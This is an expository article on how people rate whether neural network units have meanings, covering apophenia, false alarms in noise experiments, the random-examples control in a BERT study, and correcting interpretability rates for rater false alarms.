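# Control conditions and apophenia in human ratings of neural network features

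## How people judge whether a unit has a meaning

A human interpretability rating is a person's judgement on whether some internal part of a neural network has a meaning that people can put into words. Researchers need these judgements because training sets the network's weights, often billions of them, and people have to find out afterwards what the parts do. The field that studies this is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide its work into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each component does, and testing the description. Ratings help with the second step, but Sharkey and colleagues regret that the field has commonly treated descriptions as conclusions.

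Researchers in this field routinely inspect examples by eye. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) surveys seven papers on the feed-forward layers of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It sorts their methods into three groups and lists some form of human inspection as the qualitative evaluation for each.

### Neurons, directions and SAE features

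When a network processes a text or an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. A neuron is one position in that list. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "neuron" only for positions in layers whose design singles out individual positions, for example by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately.

A direction is more general. It is a list of weights v, as long as the activation vector x, and its activation is the dot product of the two:

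a(x) = x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ

Suppose a layer of three neurons has the activation vector (2, 5, 1). The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) then has an activation of 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A neuron is a direction with a one in a single place and zeros everywhere else, so (0, 1, 0) gives the second neuron's activation, 5. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used this definition to study neurons alongside arbitrary directions in BERT, a Google language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries.

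Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they are not the obvious units to rate. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and use monosemantic for a unit that responds to only one thing. A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Under this hypothesis, the combinations rarely interfere with one another because only a few of the properties occur in any one input.

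If that is right, the meaningful directions need not line up with neurons, and something has to find them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the first as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f(x) is the activation of one SAE feature. To compute the activation, the SAE takes the dot product of x − b with a second learned direction w, adds a constant c, and sets negative results to zero: f(x) = max(0, w · (x − b) + c). Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given input. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the SAE learned 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

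Researchers still use neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. A "unit" is whatever a rater judges, whether a neuron, a direction or an SAE feature.

### A rating session

The researcher first runs a large collection of inputs through the network and records the unit's activation on each. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels, and took one activation vector per sentence. Other studies record an activation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researcher then sorts the inputs by activation and gives the rater those with the highest values, called the top-activating examples.

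Elhage and colleagues typically showed a rater 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long. Red shading marked the tokens on which the neuron was active, and its darkness varied with the strength of the activation. The rater spent one or two minutes skimming the snippets for a common theme. The rater was instructed to mark the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, and not interpretable otherwise.

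The procedure is much the same with images. In the user study of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five top-activating photographs, with activation scores printed over the patches of each image, and named the concept they thought the unit responded to. They then scored further images themselves. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do this for two units. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes much shorter tasks, in which crowd workers judged ready-made descriptions of neurons. Each task took about 15 seconds and paid five cents.

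The other material shown to raters varies a good deal. Some screens show only the examples with the highest activations. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at high activations and only show that they respond to a mixture of things at lower ones. Raters for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) were judging more than the example texts, because they first saw the tokens on which the unit was most active and then the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the unit off.

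### Verdicts, scores and the interpretability rate

The simplest verdict is yes or no, sometimes with a "maybe" in between, as in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *Jumping Ahead* (2024). The standard for a "yes" varies enough that a unit could pass in one study and fail in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted a pattern if at least three of ten sentences showed it, while Elhage and colleagues required it in 80% of the strongest activations. The raters for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked for a clear pattern in all of the top 20 examples and in a random sample of weaker ones.

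Raters can also give their verdict as a number. *Sparse Feature Circuits* asked raters to describe each unit, then score its interpretability and the complexity of its meaning, each from 0 to 100. With a scale, raters don't have to say yes to a unit they find unclear, but the average is hard to interpret because a mean of 50 could come from units that are all half clear or from a set in which half are perfectly clear and half are completely unclear.

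Bricken and colleagues used a points rubric. The rater forms an interpretation and then awards

- up to 3 points for confidence in it;
- up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it;
- up to 3 for how well it fits the output tokens that the unit makes more likely;
- 1 point if some of those output tokens do not fit but have clearly smaller or larger effects than the ones that do;
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation is.

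The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its output tokens cannot also earn the single point for separating good ones from bad. Such a rubric requires raters to spell out their reasons, but it also adds together the rater's state of mind, the fit to the inputs, and the unit's effect on the output, which are quite different things.

The interpretability rate is the number of units that raters call interpretable divided by the number they rated. Yes-or-no verdicts can be counted directly, but a "maybe" has to be counted as a yes or a no, and a score needs a threshold. Bricken and colleagues, "very subjectively", found features quite interpretable above 8 points. The rate is also less certain when the sample is small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that all 20 neurons in a random sample responded to a specific concept. If only 86% of a network's neurons would pass such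 an inspection, all 20 in a random sample would still pass about one time in twenty.

The rate also depends on which units are counted, because researchers usually discard some before the rating starts. Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 features that were active on none of 100 million examples and 292 more that were active on fewer than one in a million. If all 3,636 remaining features had been given a yes, the rate for the whole SAE would have been 89%, counting the discarded features as failures. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* likewise drew its samples of 30 from "live" features only. *ScopeSAE* (2026), in which a language model gave the scores, took its 100 features per method from a pool already labelled "interpretable" because they had passed filters on their activations and on the number of contexts. Leaving out units that never activate is reasonable,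 since there is nothing to show a rater, but the rate then describes only the units that passed the filter.

### Four claims behind a "yes"

Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A rater who sees them will probably say yes, this neuron has a meaning, and write down "song titles". Readers may take that verdict to support any of four claims:

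1. The sentences on the screen share a property.
2. The neuron responds to that property in general.
3. The network learned this response in training.
4. The network uses it to produce its output.

A rating session directly checks only whether sentences share a property, and other claims about a unit's meaning need their own checks. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a pattern as any property shared by a set of sentences, whether structural (they are all the same length) or lexical (they all contain some variant of "coat of arms"). A second rater can look at the same sentences and agree or disagree. Neither rater needs to know anything about the network, and they could judge ten sentences from a newspaper the same way.

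The rater cannot tell from the sentences they saw whether the neuron responds to song titles in general. Neuron 221 did not, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that its top examples from Wikipedia were about historical events and dates, and its top examples from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Bricken and colleagues call a unit specific if the property is usually present when the unit is active, and sensitive if the unit is usually active when the property is present. Top-activating examples give some evidence of specificity at high activations but almost none of sensitivity, because they leave out inputs that have the property but fail to activate the unit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their own sessions, and in a later note they became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their top examples.

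Several checks look beyond the examples that activate a unit most strongly. One is to write a description of the unit and test whether it picks out the right inputs. Annotators for *SAEExplainer* (2026) were given a description and two similar texts, and chose the text that they thought activated the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested descriptions on examples from every tenth of the activation range, and found that descriptions written from top examples alone were more specific but less sensitive. Another check is to generate new texts that should activate the unit and count how many do. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that had automated interpretability scores above 0.9 but were not activated by any of the new texts, although in three cases the problem may have been the texts.

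Fully investigating a unit takes far longer than rating it. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used different experiments to support each of three claims about certain neurons in an image network: that curves cause them to activate, that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and that they have no meaningful second function. Elhage and colleagues count two papers and seven lines of evidence in the work on this handful of neurons.

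Even a specific and sensitive unit may owe its meaning to the data rather than to training. Words recur in text, and topics have their own vocabulary. Much of this structure survives in the outputs of untrained layers, so a unit in an untrained network could respond selectively to a single word. To check whether training made the difference, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model, which keeps the individual weights but destroys their arrangement, and repeated the analysis on the shuffled model.

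Whether the network uses a feature is a further question. An SAE learns from activations alone, so its features could in principle describe regularities in the text that the rest of the network does not use. Top-activating examples cannot settle this because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, they show only a correlation between inputs and activations. Researchers can test it by intervening on the feature. Bricken and colleagues subtracted a feature's contribution f(x)d from the activation vector, ran the rest of the network, and recorded how the predicted probability of each token changed. They also held a feature at a high value and read the text the model produced. If a unit labeled "Arabic script" matters to the network, removing it should make Arabic text harder to predict, and forcing it on should produce Arabic characters.

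All of this assumes that the rater was right about the examples on the screen, which may not have been the case. Every direction, meaningful or not, has ten sentences at the top of its sorted list. A rater can try out topic, grammar, length, tone and any repeated word until something fits, and people are prone to apophenia, the perception of meaningful patterns in random material. An interpretability rate of 60% might therefore reflect the units, the raters, or both. To tell which, we would need to know how the same raters would respond if there were nothing to find.

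## Apophenia and the evidence from experiments with noise

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia in 1958 to describe the early stages of schizophrenia. His patients saw connections without any reason to, and felt that these connections were abnormally meaningful. The word now applies to healthy people too.

Pareidolia is apophenia in perception. *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia* defines it as the perception of meaningful images or patterns in ambiguous stimuli, such as faces in clouds. In 1877, astronomers thought they saw faint straight lines on Mars, which some took for canals. The lines disappeared when telescopes and photographs improved.

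The clustering illusion is the tendency to look for a cause behind streaks and clusters that chance produces. It happens because people expect random events to be spread more evenly than they are. During the Second World War, Londoners had theories about why German flying bombs hit some districts more than others. In 1946, R. D. Clarke compared the impacts with a random scatter and found a close fit, so chance alone could account for the clusters.

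Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an idea one already has and to give that evidence too much weight. For example, a rater might decide after reading two sentences that a neuron responds to songs, then search the other eight for anything musical.

### Letters and faces in noise

Psychologists measure how often people see things that aren't there by showing them images of noise. The experimenters generate the images, so they know that none contains a target and that every report of one is a false alarm.

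Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, used white noise, which has no structure, and asked observers to detect the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. The observers "firmly believed" that they had seen the letter and the smile.

They could have been pressing buttons at random, but a technique called reverse correlation can rule this out. The researcher averages all the noise images to which a person answered yes, averages those to which the person answered no, and subtracts:

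C = average("yes" images) − average("no" images)

If the answers are random, the two averages converge as the number of images grows, and C becomes a flat grey. If the person tends to say yes when the speckles are darker where the strokes of an S would be, a faint S appears in C. Gosselin and Schyns used this method to produce pictures of what their observers had been looking for.

Smith, Gosselin and Schyns repeated the exercise with faces in 2012, using 10,500 noise images. The website Cogsci.nl shows the resulting pictures for five participants, and the outlines of faces in them are reasonably clear. The participants were therefore responding to something in the noise, some patches of which look slightly more like a face than others.

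These experiments needed a few very patient observers, but Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, recruited 699 students and showed each of them 480 noise images made of randomly placed dark blobs. Each image appeared for at most 0.6 seconds. The students first practised on images, half of which had a real face or letter blended into the noise. Rieth and colleagues then removed the targets without telling them. The students still reported faces in 32% of the images in one experiment and 36% in another, and letters in 36%. A few guessed that the targets were gone and never reported one, but the vast majority said afterwards that they were convinced some of the images had contained a target.

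The averaged images from this study are less tidy. For letters, the dark patches that prompted a yes were near the centre, where the practice letters had been. For faces, they were scattered across the image, with a bias to the left. The average showed something like eyes, a nose and a mouth only when the researchers drew an oval around the area where a face should be. Rieth and colleagues suggest that people were responding to face-like shapes wherever they appeared, but could not rule out that different people were watching different parts of the screen.

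Several brain-scanning studies used the same kind of noise. In *Detecting faces in pure noise images* (2008), Zhang, Liu and colleagues told 16 students that half of the images contained a face, and the students reported seeing one in 35.5% of the images. A brain region that responds strongly to real faces was more active when they said yes than when they said no, which suggests that at least some of them experienced seeing a face. *Seeing Jesus in Toast* (Liu and colleagues, 2014) was a similar study of faces and letters, and had 20 participants according to CBS News.

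In *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019) tried to build on these results with nine participants, but could not reproduce the brain activity for the group as a whole. Four people had strong activity in the face regions, while the other five had none, even at very lenient statistical thresholds. The number of faces a person reported did not explain the difference. Months later, the researchers were able to question three of the five. Two said that they had not seen any faces and had pressed the button because they thought they were supposed to, or, as one participant put it, "because you expected me to see faces".

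This makes the rates hard to interpret. A false-alarm rate of 35% might mean that people saw a face in about a third of the images, that they saw none but reported faces to be cooperative, or some of both. Three people is a tiny sample, but the problem is general because the experimenter usually has only the button press as evidence.

### Instructions and the expected share of real items

The participants in these studies had good reason to say yes. Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zimmermann and colleagues told their participants that half of the images contained a target. Rieth and colleagues told theirs to answer yes about half the time, and added that people who feel they are guessing can be quite accurate.

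Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023), in *No common factor for illusory percepts*, used the images from Liu's study but dropped this instruction. They told 82 adults only that the targets in the last block would be very hard to detect. The false-alarm rate fell to 10%, and 30% of the participants had no false alarms.

| Study | People | What the experimenters told them | "Yes" answers to pure noise |
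|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | Half the images contain a face | 35.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | about 20 | Half the images contain a target | 34% for faces, 38% for letters |
| Rieth and colleagues | 699 | Answer yes about half the time | 32% to 36% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 9 | Half the images contain a face | 23.5% |
| Lhotka and colleagues | 82 | Targets will be very hard to detect | 10% |

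Lhotka and colleagues had changed the wording to relieve participants of the pressure to report things they had not seen. They also showed the images for only 0.15 seconds, and their monitors and surroundings were different. The shorter display is unlikely to explain the drop, because it was meant to make the task harder and so produce more false alarms. Still, this is a comparison between laboratories, and an experiment that gave different instructions to randomly chosen halves of one sample would be better evidence.

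Rieth and colleagues compared the same students' responses with and without real targets. During practice, when half the images had visible targets, the students reported targets in only 3% to 10% of the pure-noise images. This rose to around 30% in the first block without any targets and around 40% in the main experiment, although the kind of noise stayed the same. (These figures exclude students with fewer than five false alarms in the main experiment, so they are somewhat too high for the whole group.) In the easy face block, students said yes to 97% of the faces and 5% of the noise images, or 51% of all images, so the real faces were enough to fill the quota of "about half". Once the faces were removed, students could fill it only by saying yes to noise.

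Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks, explains why expectations should matter even to a careful and honest observer. Suppose that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a face. For pure noise, the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For images with a face, the distribution has the same shape but its mean is higher by an amount d′, which measures how well the observer can tell the two apart. The observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If a share p of the images contain a face, the threshold that leads to the fewest errors is

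threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln((1 − p)/p)

In a difficult task with d′ = 1, an observer who believes half of the images contain faces should set the threshold at 0.5, and will then say yes to 31% of the pure-noise images. One who believes a tenth contain faces should set it at 2.7, and will say yes to fewer than 1%. One who believes 80% contain faces should set it at −0.89, and will say yes to 81%. All three are equally good at telling faces from noise, so if the images are all noise, the last observer has a high false-alarm rate merely from acting sensibly on a false belief.

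People can also badly underestimate how many trials contain only noise. In *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity*, 25 participants judged the orientation of faint striped patterns, which were missing from half of the trials. Afterwards, they estimated on average that only 14% of trials had been pure noise. On 36% of the trials without a pattern, they reported with high confidence that they had seen one. Their average confidence on a four-point scale was only slightly higher when there was a pattern (2.49) than when there was not (2.19). The false percepts did not follow the cues that the experimenters had used to create particular expectations. A general belief that there was usually a pattern to see may have mattered more than a specific idea of what it would be.

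### Loss of control

Researchers have also studied whether some states of mind make people more prone to apophenia. The best-known claim comes from Whitson and Galinsky (2008). *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* reports six experiments in which participants who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, find false correlations in stock market information, perceive conspiracies and develop superstitions. Whitson and Galinsky proposed that people who lack control have a greater need for structure and satisfy it by finding patterns. In support of this, the effect was weaker when participants had a chance to affirm their sense of self beforehand.

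Medical Xpress (2008) describes a writing exercise used to induce a lack of control. Participants wrote about a situation in which they had had no control, then read short stories, including one about an employee who was passed over for promotion. Participants who felt powerless tended to blame private conversations between the employee's co-workers and the boss.

Later studies have weakened the evidence for this result. In 2011, *Lacking Control* reported two experiments in which people who lacked control saw more illusory patterns in bad circumstances, but in good circumstances saw many fewer images than people with full control. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of agents. They found no overall effect, and their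 Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence, favoured the absence. They also redid an earlier meta-analysis and found a relatively small effect, along with strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

I would not rely on the claim that writing about a loss of control makes people see more patterns.

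The evidence against the original finding about images in noise is less direct, because van Elk and Lodder mostly measured beliefs. The observation that people report things in noise does not depend on this work. In a rating study, what raters are told about the task seems a much bigger concern than how powerful they feel.

### From seeing shapes to inventing rules

The participants in the noise experiments knew what they were looking for, whereas a rater has to come up with the pattern as well as detect it. The rater's task is closer to one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, he told them whether the set followed the rule.

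A typical participant in Wason's experiment suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12. Wason says the numbers fit his rule. After 20, 22, 24 and a few more triples also fit, the participant announces this guess as the rule. The guess is wrong because Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed the mistake, since it breaks the participant's rule but follows Wason's. Most participants announced at least one wrong rule. People tend to test cases that should fit their rule rather than cases that should break it.

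A guessed rule can be wrong because it is too narrow and misses cases that follow the true rule, or because it is too broad and includes cases that don't. Testing only cases that fit the guess can reveal that it is too broad, since some of the answers will be no, but never that it is too narrow. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this habit is therefore often reasonable, and that Wason's task makes it look worse than it is because the obvious guess is much narrower than the true rule.

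Top-activating examples can expose a description that is too narrow, since some of them will not fit it, but not one that is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to questions about Johnny Cash's lyrics. The descriptions "music", "questions" and "English text" would all fit every example, and "English text" would fit the examples for any other unit too if the dataset is in English.

A lenient standard also weakens the check that raters do have. If one sentence in ten has some property, such as mentioning a place, the chance that at least three of ten random sentences have it is about 7%. Three is enough to pass Bolukbasi and colleagues' standard. But raters do not choose a property in advance, and if a rater considers 20 unrelated properties that are each this common, the chance that at least one passes is about 77%.

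The 80% standard that Elhage and colleagues used is much harder to pass by luck. A property that 10% of all snippets have will practically never appear in at least 16 of 20 random snippets. But a property that 70% have will do so about a quarter of the time, so even a strict standard offers little protection against very broad descriptions.

### Which results apply to a rater reading ten sentences

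The percentages from the noise experiments do not apply to ratings of neural network features. People in those experiments saw faint shapes for a fraction of a second, whereas a rater has a minute or two to read legible sentences. Nobody will see the name Eric Clapton in a sentence that doesn't contain it. The top-activating examples for most units in image networks are also easy to make out, because they are ordinary photographs.

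Lhotka and colleagues found some evidence that reading meaning into clear material is a different tendency from seeing things in noise. They also gave their participants colour photographs of woods, clouds and man-made objects, and up to ten seconds to find an animal, face or human-like body in each. People who found more of these figures scored higher on a questionnaire about delusional ideas (a correlation of 0.36), but false alarms in the noise task did not correlate significantly with any other measure. This evidence is only suggestive, because so few people had many false alarms in noise that a correlation would have been hard to detect, and because finding a figure in the photographs counted as a correct answer.

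Random sentences also differ from noise because they really do have things in common. White noise contains no faces, but ten random questions from Quora may well include four about relationships. A rater who writes "relationships" has described the sentences correctly, and is wrong only in thinking that they were chosen because the unit responds to that topic. This is closer to the Londoners' mistake about the bombs than to seeing canals on Mars, and looking more carefully at the sentences will not correct it.

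The wording of the question can help separate these two judgements. *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson’s disease* describes a clinical test in which patients have up to 60 seconds to look at each noise image. If a patient says that something looks like a face, the examiner asks whether there is an actual face or just something that resembles one, and counts the response as pareidolia only if the patient says there is an actual face. Researchers could likewise ask raters separately whether the sentences share a theme and whether that theme is specific enough to suggest that something selected the sentences.

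The findings about how people decide to answer are more relevant than those about what they see. A rater who has to write down what a unit responds to is under the same pressure as the participants who pressed the button to oblige the experimenter. A rater who has read that most SAE features are interpretable also expects most of them to be real, and so has a reason to accept weak patterns, like the observer who expects faces in 80% of the images. Asking raters how sure they are only partly solves this, because people were often confident about patterns that did not exist. Bricken and colleagues' rubric even gives higher scores for confidence.

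Zhang and colleagues gave 16 students the same instructions, and the share of noise images in which each student reported a face ranged from 8% to 54%. People probably also differ in how readily they see patterns in sentences. Many interpretability studies use only a few raters, so with differences that large, one or two people could shift the interpretability rate considerably. A false-alarm rate from other people, or from the same people looking at other material, is therefore a poor substitute for one measured with the study's own raters and material.

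## False alarms when the examples are random

To measure false alarms, researchers can draw inputs at random from the dataset, show them alongside the real examples as if they too were a unit's top-activating examples, and count how often raters report a meaning for them. This is called a random-examples control, or shuffled control. Bolukbasi and colleagues included one in their study of BERT, so their false-alarm rate comes from the same raters and the same kind of sentences as their main result.

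### The BERT experiment

Many neurons, like neuron 221, seemed to change their meaning from one dataset to another, so the researchers set up a rating experiment to see how widespread the problem was.

Each screen showed ten sentences from one of the four datasets (two of the datasets came from Wikipedia). The sentences were either the top ten by activation for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Raters knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. They decided whether the set contained a pattern, which had to fit at least three sentences, and marked the sentences that fitted it. Two people rated each set.

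| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both raters found a pattern | Raters disagreed | Neither found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The raters found far fewer patterns in random sentences than in top-activating ones, so they were not saying yes to everything. But they found patterns just as often for random directions as for neurons. Without that comparison, an interpretability rate of 80% would have looked like good evidence that BERT's neurons stand for particular concepts.

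Patterns were also larger in top-activating sentences, covering an average of 6.80 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.89 for random directions, compared with 5.05 for random sentences. The standard deviations were all around two sentences, so a pattern's size does not reliably show which group it came from, and one that covers six of the ten sentences would be unremarkable in any of the three.

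The false-alarm rate seems to depend on the text. Neither rater found a pattern in any of the five random sets from Quora, but at least one rater found a pattern in 12 of the 18 random sets from the two Wikipedia datasets. These samples are very small, but they suggest that a false-alarm rate measured on one dataset may not apply to another.

### How large the false-alarm rate was

The 14% figure counts only the random sets in which both raters found a pattern. At least one rater found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets, or 52%. The raters said yes in 19 of their 58 individual verdicts, or 33%. A study with one rater per unit would therefore probably have a false-alarm rate closer to 33% than to 14%, if its raters and texts were similar. Counting individual verdicts also raises the rates for top-activating sentences, to 84% for neurons and 91% for random directions.

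The two raters agreed about which random sets had a pattern only slightly more often than expected by chance. They both found a pattern in four sets, disagreed about 11, and both found nothing in 14. If each had independently said yes to a third of the sets, those numbers would have been about three, 13 and 13. This suggests that many of the patterns depended on the rater.

Bolukbasi and colleagues list annotator error as one cause of their results, and the six raters differed considerably. Raters could report several patterns in one set, and their averages ranged from under 0.6 patterns per set to 1.6. Some of this variation may come from the sets themselves, since the raters did not all judge the same ones.

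The sample is also small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. The 95% Wilson interval for four out of 29 is about 5% to 31%. The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 1% to 26%, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals are unreliable for small samples and that Wilson's performs well. Estimating a rate of around 14% to within five percentage points would take about 185 random sets.

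The Wilson intervals for neurons (61% to 91%) and random directions (66% to 91%) do not overlap with the interval for random sentences, so the difference between each of them and random sentences is well supported. The comparison between neurons and random directions is much less precise. Results like these could fairly easily occur even if neurons were 15 points better or worse than random directions.

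### Real coincidences in random sentences

Even properties that fewer than one sentence in ten has can cause false alarms, if a rater considers enough of them. Suppose that 5% of the sentences in a dataset have some property, such as mentioning a river. The probability that at least three of ten random sentences have it is

P = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.0115

or about 1.2%. The three subtracted terms are the probabilities that none, one or two of the sentences have the property. Now suppose that the rater would notice any of 50 such properties, and that the properties are independent of one another. The probability that at least one of them appears three times is

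1 − (1 − 0.0115)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.44

So an attentive rater who never makes a mistake about a sentence could still find a pattern in 44% of random sets.

This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many properties a rater considers, and real properties overlap. A sentence about a battle, for example, is also likely to contain a date. Overlap makes at least one match less likely, but raters can make a match more likely by widening a category once they have seen the sentences. One pattern in the BERT study was "Africa (mostly Somalia)", which would have covered fewer sentences if the rater had counted only Somalia.

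Most of the patterns that raters found in random sets were probably broad themes common in the dataset rather than rare coincidences, unless the raters were generous about which sentences fitted. The patterns covered five sentences on average. A property that 5% of sentences have will appear in five or more of ten random sentences only about once in 16,000 sets, but one that 30% have will do so about 15% of the time. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise took the 14% as a sign that their datasets are skewed towards certain topics.

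*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons* argues that false discoveries in interpretability become more likely in the same way as the number of possible explanations grows.

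Raters cannot count the ideas they consider as they read, so researchers cannot use the usual correction of demanding stronger evidence as the number of hypotheses grows. A random-examples control works without that count. Raters search random sentences for a pattern in the same way they search the real examples, and the researcher records how often they report finding one.

### Why the top sentences for a random direction have a pattern

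Both raters found patterns for 82% of random directions, but the same raters did so for only 14% of random sets of sentences. Coincidence cannot explain the higher rate, so the top sentences for random directions must have had more in common than sentences chosen at random.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors. Plotted as points in space, questions about song lyrics form one cluster and mathematical formulas another. The top sentences for a direction are those furthest along it, and they often include several from the same cluster. A rater then sees a clear theme, even if the direction has no particular connection with it. The researchers call such a theme a local concept. A global concept would become steadily more common as one moved along the direction from any starting point.

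To test this explanation, the researchers compared each top sentence with its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space and with the other top sentences for the same direction. If the top sentences come from one cluster, they should be about as similar to one another as they are to their nearest neighbours. The score for overlap between the two sets of similarities averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern scored higher in all four datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level in the two from Wikipedia.

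The clusters also explain why neuron 221 seemed to change its meaning. The four datasets occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. Moving in the same direction therefore leads to song lyrics among the Quora questions and to dated events in Wikipedia. The neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

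A few unusual sentences appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The patterns persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or even 10%, so these outliers don't fully explain them. But the screens for different neurons often shared sentences, so the verdicts were not fully independent. A rater who recognised a sentence from an earlier screen could also have guessed that the set was not random.

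Some directions in BERT may still have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. Within any one dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, though that is still far more than expected by chance. The tokens that showed it most often were mainly everyday words such as "can", "is" and "that", which a rater looking for a theme in ten sentences would probably overlook.

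### Correcting the interpretability rate

If we know how often raters make mistakes, we can estimate what share of the units really have a meaning. Let t be this true share. Let s be the hit rate, the probability that a rater says yes to a unit with a meaning, and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that a rater says yes to a unit without one. The yes answers come from both kinds of unit:

observed rate = s × t + f × (1 − t) = f + (s − f) × t

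Solving for t gives

t = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Researchers have started to use it for language models that grade other models' answers, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose that raters say yes to 35% of the neurons in a model, a rate from an actual study that the section on blinding describes. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14, the true share is (0.35 − 0.14) / (0.9 − 0.14), or about 28%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.30, it is (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.9 − 0.30), or about 8%. The hit rate matters too:

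| True share if the observed rate is 35% | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.05 | 55% | 35% | 32% |
| f = 0.14 | 46% | 28% | 24% |
| f = 0.30 | 17% | 8% | 7% |

In the BERT study, raters saw a pattern in four of the 29 random sets, which is compatible with all three false-alarm rates in this table. With a control of that size, we can show that raters sometimes see patterns in random sentences, but we can't tell whether an observed rate of 35% means that about a third of the units have a meaning or that hardly any do.

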